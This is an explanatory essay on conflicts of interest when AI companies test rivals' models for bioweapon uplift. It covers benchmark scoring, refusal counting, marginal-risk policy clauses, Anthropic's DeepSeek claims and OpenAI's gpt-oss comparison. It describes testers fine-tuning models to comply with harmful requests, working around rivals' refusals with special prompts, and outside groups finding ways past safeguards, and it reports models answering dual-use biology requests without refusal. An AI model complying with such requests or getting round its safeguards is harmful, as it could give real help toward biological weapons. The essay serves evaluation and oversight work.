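# Conflicts of interest when AI companies repeat each other's biological risk evaluations

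## What it means to repeat a rival's biological risk evaluation

Many companies that build large AI models test them before release for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. They publish the results, usually much shortened, in a "system card" or "model report" released with the model. The developer, meaning the company or laboratory that builds and releases the model, mostly runs these tests on its own product and decides for itself what the results mean.

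An outside team (the replicator) can check such a result by repeating the test on the same model (the target model). Few organisations have the staff, computing power and biological expertise to do this, and several of those that do are AI developers themselves. A replicator that is also a developer, or peer company, competes with the firm whose model it tests and stands to gain or lose from what it finds.

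Strictly, repeating an evaluation means asking the same version of the model the same questions under the same settings. People also use the word more loosely, when a company runs its own test, or a public one, on a rival's model and compares the scores.

### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, sorted biological safety evaluations into benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and uplift studies in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025).

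A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually marked automatically. One of the best known, the Virology Capabilities Test, comes from the non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety and covers laboratory troubleshooting. Each question offers four to ten statements, and the model gets the point only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Reflection AI develops open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on the text-only questions of 21.1% for human experts and 52% for the company's own model, Beam.

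Benchmarks are easy to rerun, and their scores are easy to compare across models and years but harder to interpret. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the published tests of eight developers. They concluded that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little danger, but that a high score is ambiguous because question lists leave out much of what makes the real work hard. High scores are now the norm. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference of 31% on a companion test about human pathogens, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, states that even a poor score is reassuring only if the test is sensitive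 to the ability in question and the testers drew out what the model could do.

In expert red-teaming, biologists or security specialists try to get dangerous help from the model in open-ended sessions, following up on its answers. They can find weaknesses that a prepared list of questions would miss. The outcome depends heavily on who the experts are and how much time they have, and Ho and Berg found that developers' reports often omit such details.

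An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting biological and chemical tests, uses a definition in which the baseline is tools people already have, such as internet search. Of the three designs, this one comes nearest to measuring what a government would want to know. It also costs the most, because researchers must recruit and supervise participants and pay experts to mark the results. Many uplift studies stop at a written plan, so they don't test manual skill. Moving into a real laboratory would help, but Ho and Berg warn that such a study could still err in either direction, because it might supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or end long before a determined attacker would give up.

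NTI holds that none of these tests measures biological risk directly. To infer a risk from a result, someone has to specify an attacker, a setting and a route to harm, then show that the model removes an obstacle on that route.

### What a model can do, and how well its safeguards hold

A tester who calls a model dangerous may mean that it can do harmful things or that users can easily get it to do them. Safeguards, such as refusals trained into the model and filters that block harmful requests, are meant to make those abilities harder to use.

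To measure a model's capability, a tester needs its safeguards removed or switched off. Developers often keep a helpful-only version of a model for this purpose, one without the training that makes it refuse. They can also switch off the filters, as OpenAI did for the outside test described in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). A safeguard test, by contrast, measures how well the safeguards work. The benchmark in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* scores a model on whether it refuses high-risk requests and still answers harmless ones, and a model can do well on it regardless of how much it knows.

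Beam's results on the two tests could support very different headlines. It had the highest score of the 13 models on the human-pathogen test, at 61%, but also the second-highest refusal rate on BioTIER's high-risk requests, at 64.6%. Ten of the other models refused 35.9% or fewer of those requests.

Refusals can also hide a model's capability from an outsider entirely. In April 2026, Meta compared its new model with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Claude refused so many of the biological questions that Meta left Claude's capability scores blank. This was the right choice, because a zero would have implied that Claude didn't know the answers. Meta could still report that Claude refused 95.4% of the requests on BioTIER, which gives some information about Claude's safeguards but almost none about what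 Claude could do without them.

### Capability thresholds

These results matter commercially because developers have tied them to release decisions. A typical safety policy sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it activated protections designed for models that could give people with basic technical training significant help with such weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had this ability but, as Ho and Berg recount, had decided that it could no longer clearly rule it out.

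Meta reasoned in the same way about Muse Spark. It considers a model "high risk" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of several written threat scenarios, and it could not rule that out for Muse Spark without safeguards. Under its policy, Meta could then release the model only after adding safeguards that reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". A test result can therefore determine how much engineering work a launch requires, and perhaps whether the launch happens.

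Under some policies, developers also judge a model against other companies' models. Reflection rates a model's biological risk as "Limited" if the model does not materially worsen the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. This is a judgement of marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available, and Reflection could not make it without testing other companies' models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own near a dangerous limit, and some of these companies now make the pause depend on what competitors do. A developer's own decision can thus depend on the measured danger of a rival's model.

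### The five steps of an evaluation

Every evaluation involves access, elicitation, scoring, interpretation and publication, and the tester makes a decision at each stage. In Reflection's uplift trial, for example, the company gave Beam to ten people and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to ten others, and asked them all to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus.

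A company repeating a rival's evaluation first has to establish which model it can test and in what form. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so Reflection did not need permission to test it. A company testing a closed model has to use the same interface as paying customers, with refusals on, or ask the developer for better access, which the developer may refuse. Meta was in this position with its three rivals' models, but it could switch to a helpful-only version of its own model whenever refusals threatened to spoil a result.

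Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The tester decides how much of this to do. Reflection set Kimi K3 to its maximum reasoning level, but it gave both models to people with no scientific education, who had five hours and could use no other source. This imitates a novice user reasonably well, but it is a poor way to find a model's upper limit. Small settings can also change the score. NTI gives the example of running a model at "high" reasoning effort instead of "max", which reports do not always mention.

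The tester decides what counts as success at the scoring step. Reflection hired a contractor, Nemesys Insights, to build a marking scheme with 14 weighted indicators, and an outside expert applied it to each plan. Even benchmarks leave room for choice. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Reflection counted refusals as wrong answers, while Meta removed them before calculating its scores. A model that often refuses will therefore look less capable under Reflection's rule than under Meta's.

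Repeating an evaluation also involves interpreting the results. Kimi K3's users averaged 6.6 points and Beam's averaged 0.4, but most of that gap came from one Kimi user who scored 56. The other nine Kimi users averaged about 1.1. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. Reflection interpreted the data as a slight safety advantage for its own model and concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Twenty people are too few to establish the advantage, as Reflection more or less concedes. The trial also doesn't directly measure what either model added, because no group worked from ordinary internet searches.

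The company repeating the evaluation finally decides what to disclose, to whom, and whether to name the rival. Reflection named Kimi K3 and published every participant's score. The experts had left several key indicators out of the marking scheme so that it could not serve as a guide.

### Conflict of interest

A tester has a conflict of interest when they or their employer could gain or lose from the test's result. The interest may be financial, such as a salary, shares in the company, a contract up for renewal, or sales that a rival might take. It may also be non-financial, such as a reputation, loyalty to colleagues, or a position they have argued publicly, for instance that open-weight models are safe enough to release. An employee of a peer company usually has both kinds of interest. Someone can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong.

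Even honest people can introduce bias here because the five steps involve many small decisions, most of them defensible either way. People recheck surprising results but tend not to recheck expected ones. This could have mattered in Reflection, where some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template and the marking software then treated their clear answers as missing. Reflection corrected the fault for every model. A team that looked for faults only when its own model did badly would have corrected that model's score and left its rivals' scores too low, even if nobody on the team intended it.

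A conflict of interest gives readers a reason to check a tester's result, but it doesn't make the result wrong. Companies do publish findings against their interest. Meta judged its own unprotected model to be high risk, and Reflection reported that Beam ranked first on the human-pathogen test. To show that a result is wrong, a critic has to find an error in the access, elicitation, scoring or inference.

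Deliberate distortion is a different problem. McCaslin and colleagues cite two examples from other industries: Volkswagen manipulated emissions data, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases are good evidence that companies sometimes distort safety results. But both firms were reporting on their own products, so the cases are weak evidence about how an honest team errs when evaluating a competitor's model.

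### Partly secret tests and the few published cases

A reader can often catch a biased choice if the method is public, but much of the method behind biological tests is not. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports and found that all of them were weak on sample test material and on the detailed conditions of elicitation. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic set a threshold at five times the score of people who had only the internet, which was 25%. That puts the threshold at 125%, and the report did not give the range of possible scores, so a reader could not tell what the threshold meant.

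Some of this secrecy keeps dangerous details from spreading, though Ho and Berg doubt that this explains all the gaps. Either way, outsiders must trust the result from a company that has a reason to under-report. A second team that runs the test itself can replace some of that trust with evidence. But the team may be unable to repeat the test, because even a very detailed report may rest on a private version of the model, private software around it or private questions, as McCaslin and colleagues point out.

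Very few published reports describe one developer testing another's model for biological risk. At least three are from 2026: the Muse Spark report, the Beam report and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. For the last of these, Meta ran public and private biological tests on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Meta's own model scored 23.8% on the virology test, against 25.7% for Alibaba's and 40.7% for OpenAI's, and Meta used results like these to justify an open release. OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with rival models in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year, but mainly for alignment, that is, whether models behave as their makers intend.

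In each of the three 2026 reports, the company used its own tests or shared ones to compare its new model with others, rather than repeating an evaluation that the rival had designed and run. The shared tests also differed slightly between reports. For the Code World Model comparison, Meta used 101 text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, while Reflection used 107 from a July 2026 release, so a score of 40% in one report is not equivalent to 40% in the other.

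## What a company gains from a finding about its own or a rival's model

Reflection and Meta both tested competitors' models while preparing to release their own, and both used the comparison to support the release. A developer in that position has an obvious reason to find its own model safe and the rival's dangerous. It can also have reasons to want the opposite, because customers pay for capable models and new safety rules may apply to one company or to all.

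| Whose model | Finding | Who can gain | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Safer | The developer | Faster release, lighter safeguards, fewer refusals for customers |
| Own | More dangerous | The developer | Publicity for the model's ability, a reputation for candour |
| Rival's | Safer | The rival, and sometimes the tester | The rival gets an outside endorsement; the tester avoids rules that would bind both |
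| Rival's | More dangerous | The tester | Its own model looks better guarded and adds less marginal risk; new rules may hit only the rival |

An adverse finding is a published result that makes the tested model look more dangerous or less well guarded. Competitors usually gain more from showing that a rival's safeguards are weak than from showing that its model is capable, since buyers may see high capability as a selling point. The exception is a company that wants to argue that its own release adds little danger, because that argument requires the rival's model to be capable too.

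### Calling one's own model dangerous, or a rival's safe

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that its model Astra was the first to reach "Critical", the highest level in the company's safety policy, for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's account, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Someone shopping for a capable model could easily read this as an advertisement. A drug company could read a high score on a virology test the same way.

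Such announcements also cost money. The "Critical" rating obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Anthropic went further in November 2026 and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that warned about its models only to sell them would be unlikely to stop releasing new ones. A pause can still somewhat improve a company's reputation and political influence. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

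Leniency towards a rival is harder to document. A company that sells access to closed models may find that a competitor's closed model gives real help with a biological weapon. If it publishes the finding, lawmakers may demand compulsory testing of all such models, including its own, and the competitor may decide to test it in return. Keeping quiet avoids both risks, and nobody would notice, so the lack of a clear public example does not show that this never happens. The temptation should be weaker when a law can easily treat the two companies' products differently. For instance, a finding about open-weight models may lead to rules on open weights, which would have little effect on a closed developer.

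### Marginal-risk clauses

A developer's own safety policy can give it another reason to want an adverse finding about a rival's model. Under a marginal-risk rule like Reflection's, the developer's own dangerous model adds very little risk if a rival's model already gives the same help to anyone who asks.

The reasoning is sound, but the company measuring its rival's model may benefit from a high figure. The argument can also be reused, because once a second company has released its model on the basis of the first company's, a third can cite both models.

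OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version from April 2025, has a section on this. It applies if another developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must be able to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards, which in this context means lowering them, but only on these conditions:

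- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI put a shorter version of the clause in its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Critics objected to the sentence about adjusting its requirements (Fortune, 2025), although the conditions come directly after it. Those conditions rule out the crudest abuse, in which OpenAI quietly drops its safeguards on the grounds that a competitor has none. But the competitor's safeguards still set the minimum for OpenAI's, so the worse they perform in a test, the further OpenAI may lower its own. The clause does not require an outsider to confirm the test result.

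A rival's model can also affect the decision without triggering these conditions. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, "the baseline risk from other deployments", which it estimates from other companies' models and public evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI does not have to announce how much this affected the decision. The wording may change, since Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

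Anthropic moved in a similar direction in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change by warning that, if careful companies pause alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic may now argue that its models add relatively little to the risks that other companies' systems unavoidably pose.

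If the company relies partly on that argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must set out what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

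Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. GovAI, a research organisation, notes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports assess both kinds of risk, which lets Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's overall risk too high. This makes it harder to play down a model's danger by pointing to a more dangerous one.

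An appendix to the policy can require Anthropic to match or exceed its competitors' overall level of risk reduction, and to delay its own work if necessary until it does. This duty applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a "highly capable" model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic therefore gains some freedom if it finds that even one of these competitors cannot make that case.

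The incentive is limited in biology. "Highly capable" refers to a threshold for automating AI research, so a biological score alone does not trigger the duty. Anthropic also lists its current protections against known kinds of biological weapons among the measures it expects to maintain regardless of what other companies do.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by comparing new models with the technology available at a fixed date. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the second of three biological tiers if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's later release cannot change the threshold. Anthropic uses 2023 models as the baseline in its threshold for novel weapons. But a fixed baseline doesn't settle how much danger a release adds today, which the company still has to consider when it chooses safeguards.

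Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations in the field adopt similar ones.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, creates a different incentive. A signatory can skip some steps, including testing by independent outsiders, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Broadly, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the company must not foresee risks materially different from the reference model's. The company must also know the reference model in detail and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

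A company can therefore gain by finding that the reference model has high scores but acceptable risk. If it called that model dangerous, the model would no longer be useful as a reference. In practice, the knowledge requirement is easier to meet for a company's own earlier models, and perhaps for open-weight ones, than for a competitor's closed model.

### Anthropic's warning about DeepSeek

In February 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek was "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" in one of Anthropic's biological weapons tests. He said it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing information about such weapons (TMTPost, *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test*, 2025).

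The test checked whether a model would give information about biological weapons that people could not readily find through Google or in textbooks. A model fails only if it knows the material and provides it, so the result mixes ability with refusal. Amodei's complaint was about refusal. He gave no scores with the statement, so nobody outside Anthropic could tell how large the gap was or how many models had come close.

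Seven months later, Anthropic's head of policy gave some figures in written answers to a committee of the US House of Representatives (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). Anthropic had tested R1-0528, a revised version of DeepSeek's R1 model, on 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponisation that specialists had rated "concerning". The model refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

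A gap of that size on 24 questions is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is smaller than one would expect from the public argument. Haley Stevens, the representative who asked about the test, had written that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, but the two Claude models refused about half of the questions in this set.

On ability, Clark said Anthropic had found that the R1 models lacked capabilities that would create materially new national security risks, and that R1-0528 performed about as well on biological tests as the original R1. On Anthropic's own evidence, the immediate problem was that the model would answer too much, though it did not yet know enough to change the threat. The figures do not confirm Amodei's ranking, because they cover a later version of the model and compare it with only two others.

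Cisco, the networking company, tested R1 with many kinds of harmful requests at about the same time as Amodei's statement. R1 blocked none of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B blocked 4%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 14%. On the chemical and biological requests, the three did equally badly. These results support the claim that R1 had almost no working safeguards, but they give less support to singling it out, at least against those two American models.

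There is a good case that Anthropic was right to warn people. Cisco's result agreed with Amodei's on the main point, and DeepSeek had published no policy committing it to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Clark also told Congress things that weakened Anthropic's message, including Claude's modest refusal rate and the finding about ability. He asked for a stronger government testing centre that would examine American models as well as foreign ones. (That centre has since tested Chinese models itself.)

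It is also easy to argue that the warning served Anthropic's interests. Amodei spoke just as R1 was drawing attention as a competitor. Anthropic chose the questions, and its view of what a model should refuse had presumably shaped Claude's training. Clark used the same set of answers to urge Congress to "prevent DeepSeek from accessing the infrastructure it needs to surpass U.S. AI developers". A low refusal rate is a good argument for requiring safeguards but a much weaker one for limiting a competitor's supply of chips, particularly when the model tested did not have dangerous new abilities.

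The finding about weak safeguards looks correct, and Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't change that. Amodei's claim that the model was "the worst" remains unproven. When he made it, Anthropic could have prevented most of the suspicion by publishing the refusal counts for every model it had tested, without revealing any of the questions.

### The dispute over open-weight models

The same argument came up again in July 2026, this time about open-weight models as a class. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that the two companies, which compete for customers, were both warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models. Developers of closed models stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said this scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, meaning that rules written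 for safety would protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

Amodei argued that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer cut off a user, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models agree but see this loss of control as an advantage, because no single company decides who may use the models. OpenAI, which released its own open-weight model in 2025 after comparing it with rivals' models, denied that it opposed openness. A spokesperson said that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework under which the government could evaluate new models quickly. The company had not explained how such a framework would treat open models.

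Outside testing supports the companies' factual claims. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was only a few months behind leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on cyber and biological tasks, and it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks (those with both legitimate and harmful applications) it received. However, another non-profit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of closed models from xAI and Google. Those companies can fix their models after such a discovery, but nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

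None of this shows that the companies chose their position for safety reasons. The Next Web also noted that Anthropic had previously focused on intellectual property theft and only later named safety as its main worry about open weights. A company that wanted restrictions anyway might change its reasons in this way, but so might one that had seen open models catch up, as they had in this case.

Anthropic's position on state law is better evidence about its motives. It endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports on the findings and civil penalties for violations. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions. The rules Anthropic supported would bind its own products, so it probably wasn't simply trying to burden competitors. This doesn't fully answer Sacks, though, because a rich company can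 afford compliance more easily than a small one.

The dispute also affects who can check results, because outsiders can test an open-weight model without permission, as Reflection did with Kimi K3. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a serious problem for research. Strict enough restrictions on open weights would reduce competition for closed developers and leave outsiders with fewer models to test freely.

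### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of other developers' models

Developers outside the West also publish biological results on competitors' models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory also builds models but included none of its own.

The laboratory tested whether the models could find and fix errors in biological lab procedures, what they knew about hazardous biology, and how readily they refused to share that knowledge. It then sorted the models into three zones. Green means ordinary deployment with monitoring is acceptable, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red means development or deployment should stop. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory placed no model in red but said it could not rule out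 yellow for most of them. It said any firmer claim would need more detailed study of the threats.

This conclusion is cautious and applied to Chinese and American models alike. By leaving out its own models, the laboratory also gave up the chance to rank itself above its competitors, but readers cannot see whether it would have applied the same standard to its own work. In one of the tests on laboratory procedures, the Alibaba model that marked the answers was also one of the 18 models tested. The laboratory had no obvious stake in Alibaba's score, but marking done by a model that is itself being tested should be checked.

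Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February 2026, under the same title, with 13 newer models, again all from other developers. The update covered five areas of risk but not biology, so the laboratory's biological results still describe models from July 2025 or earlier. Those results are weak evidence about the models on sale at the end of 2026.

### An experiment on competing reviewers

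These cases show what a tester stood to gain, but not whether the prospect of gain changed the result, because nobody ran the same test with and without the competition. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) ran a similar comparison with art in *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game*. Participants created images on a computer, submitted them to exhibitions and reviewed one another's entries. The researchers varied how strongly participants competed for the rewards of being exhibited. They also collected 23,627 ratings from people online as a measure of quality from outside the game.

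Under stronger competition, reviewers in the experiment gave more unfair reviews, agreed with one another less and rejected more entries. The extra rejections did not raise the average quality of the work on display, because reviewers also rejected more good work. The experiment therefore doesn't support a competitor who defends a harsh verdict on a rival by saying that competition makes people more rigorous. Competition did, however, lead participants to produce more varied and innovative images.

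The direction of the effect probably carries over to AI companies, but its size may not. Judging a picture is largely a matter of taste, whereas many biological benchmarks have answer keys that leave little room for bias in marking. Red-teaming and marking written laboratory plans are closer to the experiment, because an expert has to decide how good or how dangerous an answer is. Companies also publish under their own names and can lose credibility if someone catches an error, but far more money depends on their results than on any game. The experiment cannot show which of these differences matters more.

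## How the tester's choices change the measured danger

Before running a benchmark, the tester has to decide which version of the model to run, how many attempts to allow, which tools to provide, how to treat refusals, who marks the answers and what to compare the result with. Two honest teams can choose differently, report accurate numbers, and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Counting attempts

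Suppose a model solves 20% of a benchmark's items in one attempt, and human experts score 40%. A tester who allows one attempt per item reports 20% and concludes that the model is well below expert level. Another tester allows five attempts and counts an item as solved if any of them is right. This tester reports 67%, because the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%, and concludes that the model is well above expert level.

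The 67% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and the items equally hard, which is rarely true. If the model always solves the same fifth of the items, extra attempts add nothing. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper from OpenAI, used a formula that allows for related attempts. It gives the score after k attempts as

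1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate of one attempt and α describes how independent the attempts are. At α = 1 they are fully independent, and at α = 0 repeating the question is useless. The invented model could get any of these scores:

| How the tester counts | Assumption | Score | Against experts at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | None | 20% | Below |
| Best of five | Independent attempts, equally hard items | 67% | Above |
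| Best of five | Half the items solvable 40% of the time, the rest never | 46% | Above |
| Best of five | Related attempts, α = 0.5 | 39% | Just below |
| Best of five | The same items solved every time | 20% | Below |

The number of attempts a tester should give the model depends on whether an attacker could tell which one worked. A hacker can run five attempted break-ins and see which succeeds, but a novice with five laboratory plans usually can't tell which is correct, so a best-of-five score exaggerates the help the novice would get. In hacking tests by Wallace and colleagues, a challenge counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, and they estimated that OpenAI's gpt-oss model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. On multiple-choice biology questions, they instead tried taking the model's most common answer over many attempts, which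 did not improve the score.

The human baseline matters too. If the experts had one attempt each, a best-of-five score gives the model an advantage that they never had.

### Scoring refusals

Suppose a second invented model could answer 60% of the items but refuses half of them. If it refuses easy and hard items equally often, then out of 100 items it refuses 50, answers 30 correctly and gets 20 wrong. A tester who counts refusals as failures reports 30%, below the experts' score, while one who leaves refusals out reports 30 out of 50, or 60%, above the experts' score. Reflection and Meta differed in this way in how they counted refusals on the Virology Capabilities Test.

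Leaving out refusals gives the true figure here only because the refusals are evenly spread. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions might refuse the ones it can answer best. If all 50 refusals fell on questions it could have answered, it would get 10 of the remaining 50 right and score 20%. If it refused all 40 questions it couldn't answer and 10 it could, it would score 100%. Testers therefore prefer to measure ability with a helpful-only version.

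Counting refusals as failures makes sense when measuring how much help an ordinary user gets from a closed model with its safeguards on. It makes much less sense for a model with open weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

### The gpt-oss comparison

OpenAI faced this problem when it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Besides the version it planned to publish, it tested a worst-case version that its researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests and to perform as well on biology as they could get it to. This version represented what a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars could make from the model.

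Wallace and colleagues compared it with three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also included o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" for biology. "High" is the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The models did not get equal treatment in OpenAI's own tests:

| Model | Fine-tuned to its worst case | Web browsing | Refusals |
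|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, worst-case version | Yes | Yes | Removed by training |
| OpenAI o3 | No | Yes | Helpful-only version |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | No | No | Worked around with special prompts where needed |

Browsing was a large advantage. OpenAI had already found that it substantially improves scores on biological risk tests. The table's last column also shows how easily a report can omit a setting. The web version of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the testers worked around the rivals' refusals on long-form questions, but the PDF version omits this. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the same questions because it refused them all. A reader who saw only that zero next to the rivals' scores would badly underestimate what gpt-oss knew.

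On OpenAI's four biological tests, the worst-case gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on tacit laboratory knowledge, meaning things that people mostly learn by doing, and worse on the other three. Against the open-weight rivals it was generally the most capable model, but its lead varied:

- On tacit knowledge, it was about level with Kimi K2.
- On ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors in published laboratory procedures, it was slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528.
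- On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, random noise could explain its differences from all three rivals.
- On TroubleshootingBench, a new test built from unpublished procedures, both the worst-case and the original gpt-oss beat the rivals by a statistically significant margin.

SecureBio and OpenAI also ran four of SecureBio's tests, covering human pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare expert knowledge. On average, the worst-case gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. They did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis.

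Based on these results, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded before the release that even the worst-case gpt-oss did not reach "High". The company also decided that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, since at least one existing open model came close on most tests. Outside experts, including the non-profit evaluator METR, had commented on the method beforehand. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract of the conference version of their paper drops that phrase and concludes only that the net new harm from the release is limited.

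The choice of comparison models affected the answer to the second question. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio's tests put the worst-case gpt-oss ahead of that model. After Moonshot AI and Alibaba released new models during the testing, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with the worst-case gpt-oss, which lowered its estimated marginal risk. OpenAI was right to include them, since an attacker could download them too. But a company that is free to decide when to stop adding models can also wait for one that makes its own model's marginal risk look smaller.

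The tester also chooses which human baseline to use. On the tacit knowledge test, every model scored above 63%, the score of an individual expert at the 80th percentile, but below 80%, the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is counted. A tester could therefore accurately report either that every model beat most experts or that no model matched the experts as a group.

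Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, while the model card's results come from the released one. This may be why o3 ranks first on tacit knowledge in the card but is one point behind in the paper. A gap this small doesn't matter for safety, but it could change which model ranks first.

### Which way the unequal treatment pushed the result

OpenAI's argument about marginal risk depended on gpt-oss being only slightly more dangerous than its rivals. But OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and did not fine-tune the rivals, which made the release look more dangerous than an equal comparison would have. This unequal treatment went against OpenAI's commercial interest.

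Suppose, with invented numbers, that gpt-oss scores 50 after fine-tuning and a rival scores 47 without it. If the same fine-tuning would have raised the rival's score by 5 points, gpt-oss's lead of 3 becomes a deficit of 2. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that, for the rival models, they were "underestimating their true worst-case capabilities". They said they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model, and they expected most of the differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss. In their most equal comparison, which used the released version of gpt-oss without browsing, another open model scored at or near its level on most tests.

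The conclusion about marginal risk is therefore fairly robust to this particular bias. However, other weaknesses could have led OpenAI to understate the danger of releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI may have fallen short of the model's real worst case, and Wallace and colleagues list limited training data and simple supporting tools among the reasons they might have underestimated it. An outsider has more reason to worry about this, because the company deciding on the release also decided when its attempt at a worst case was good enough. The clear lead on TroubleshootingBench also fits the conclusion less well than the other results do.

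Wallace and colleagues also wanted developers to look at absolute risk, since small gaps can add up over several open releases.

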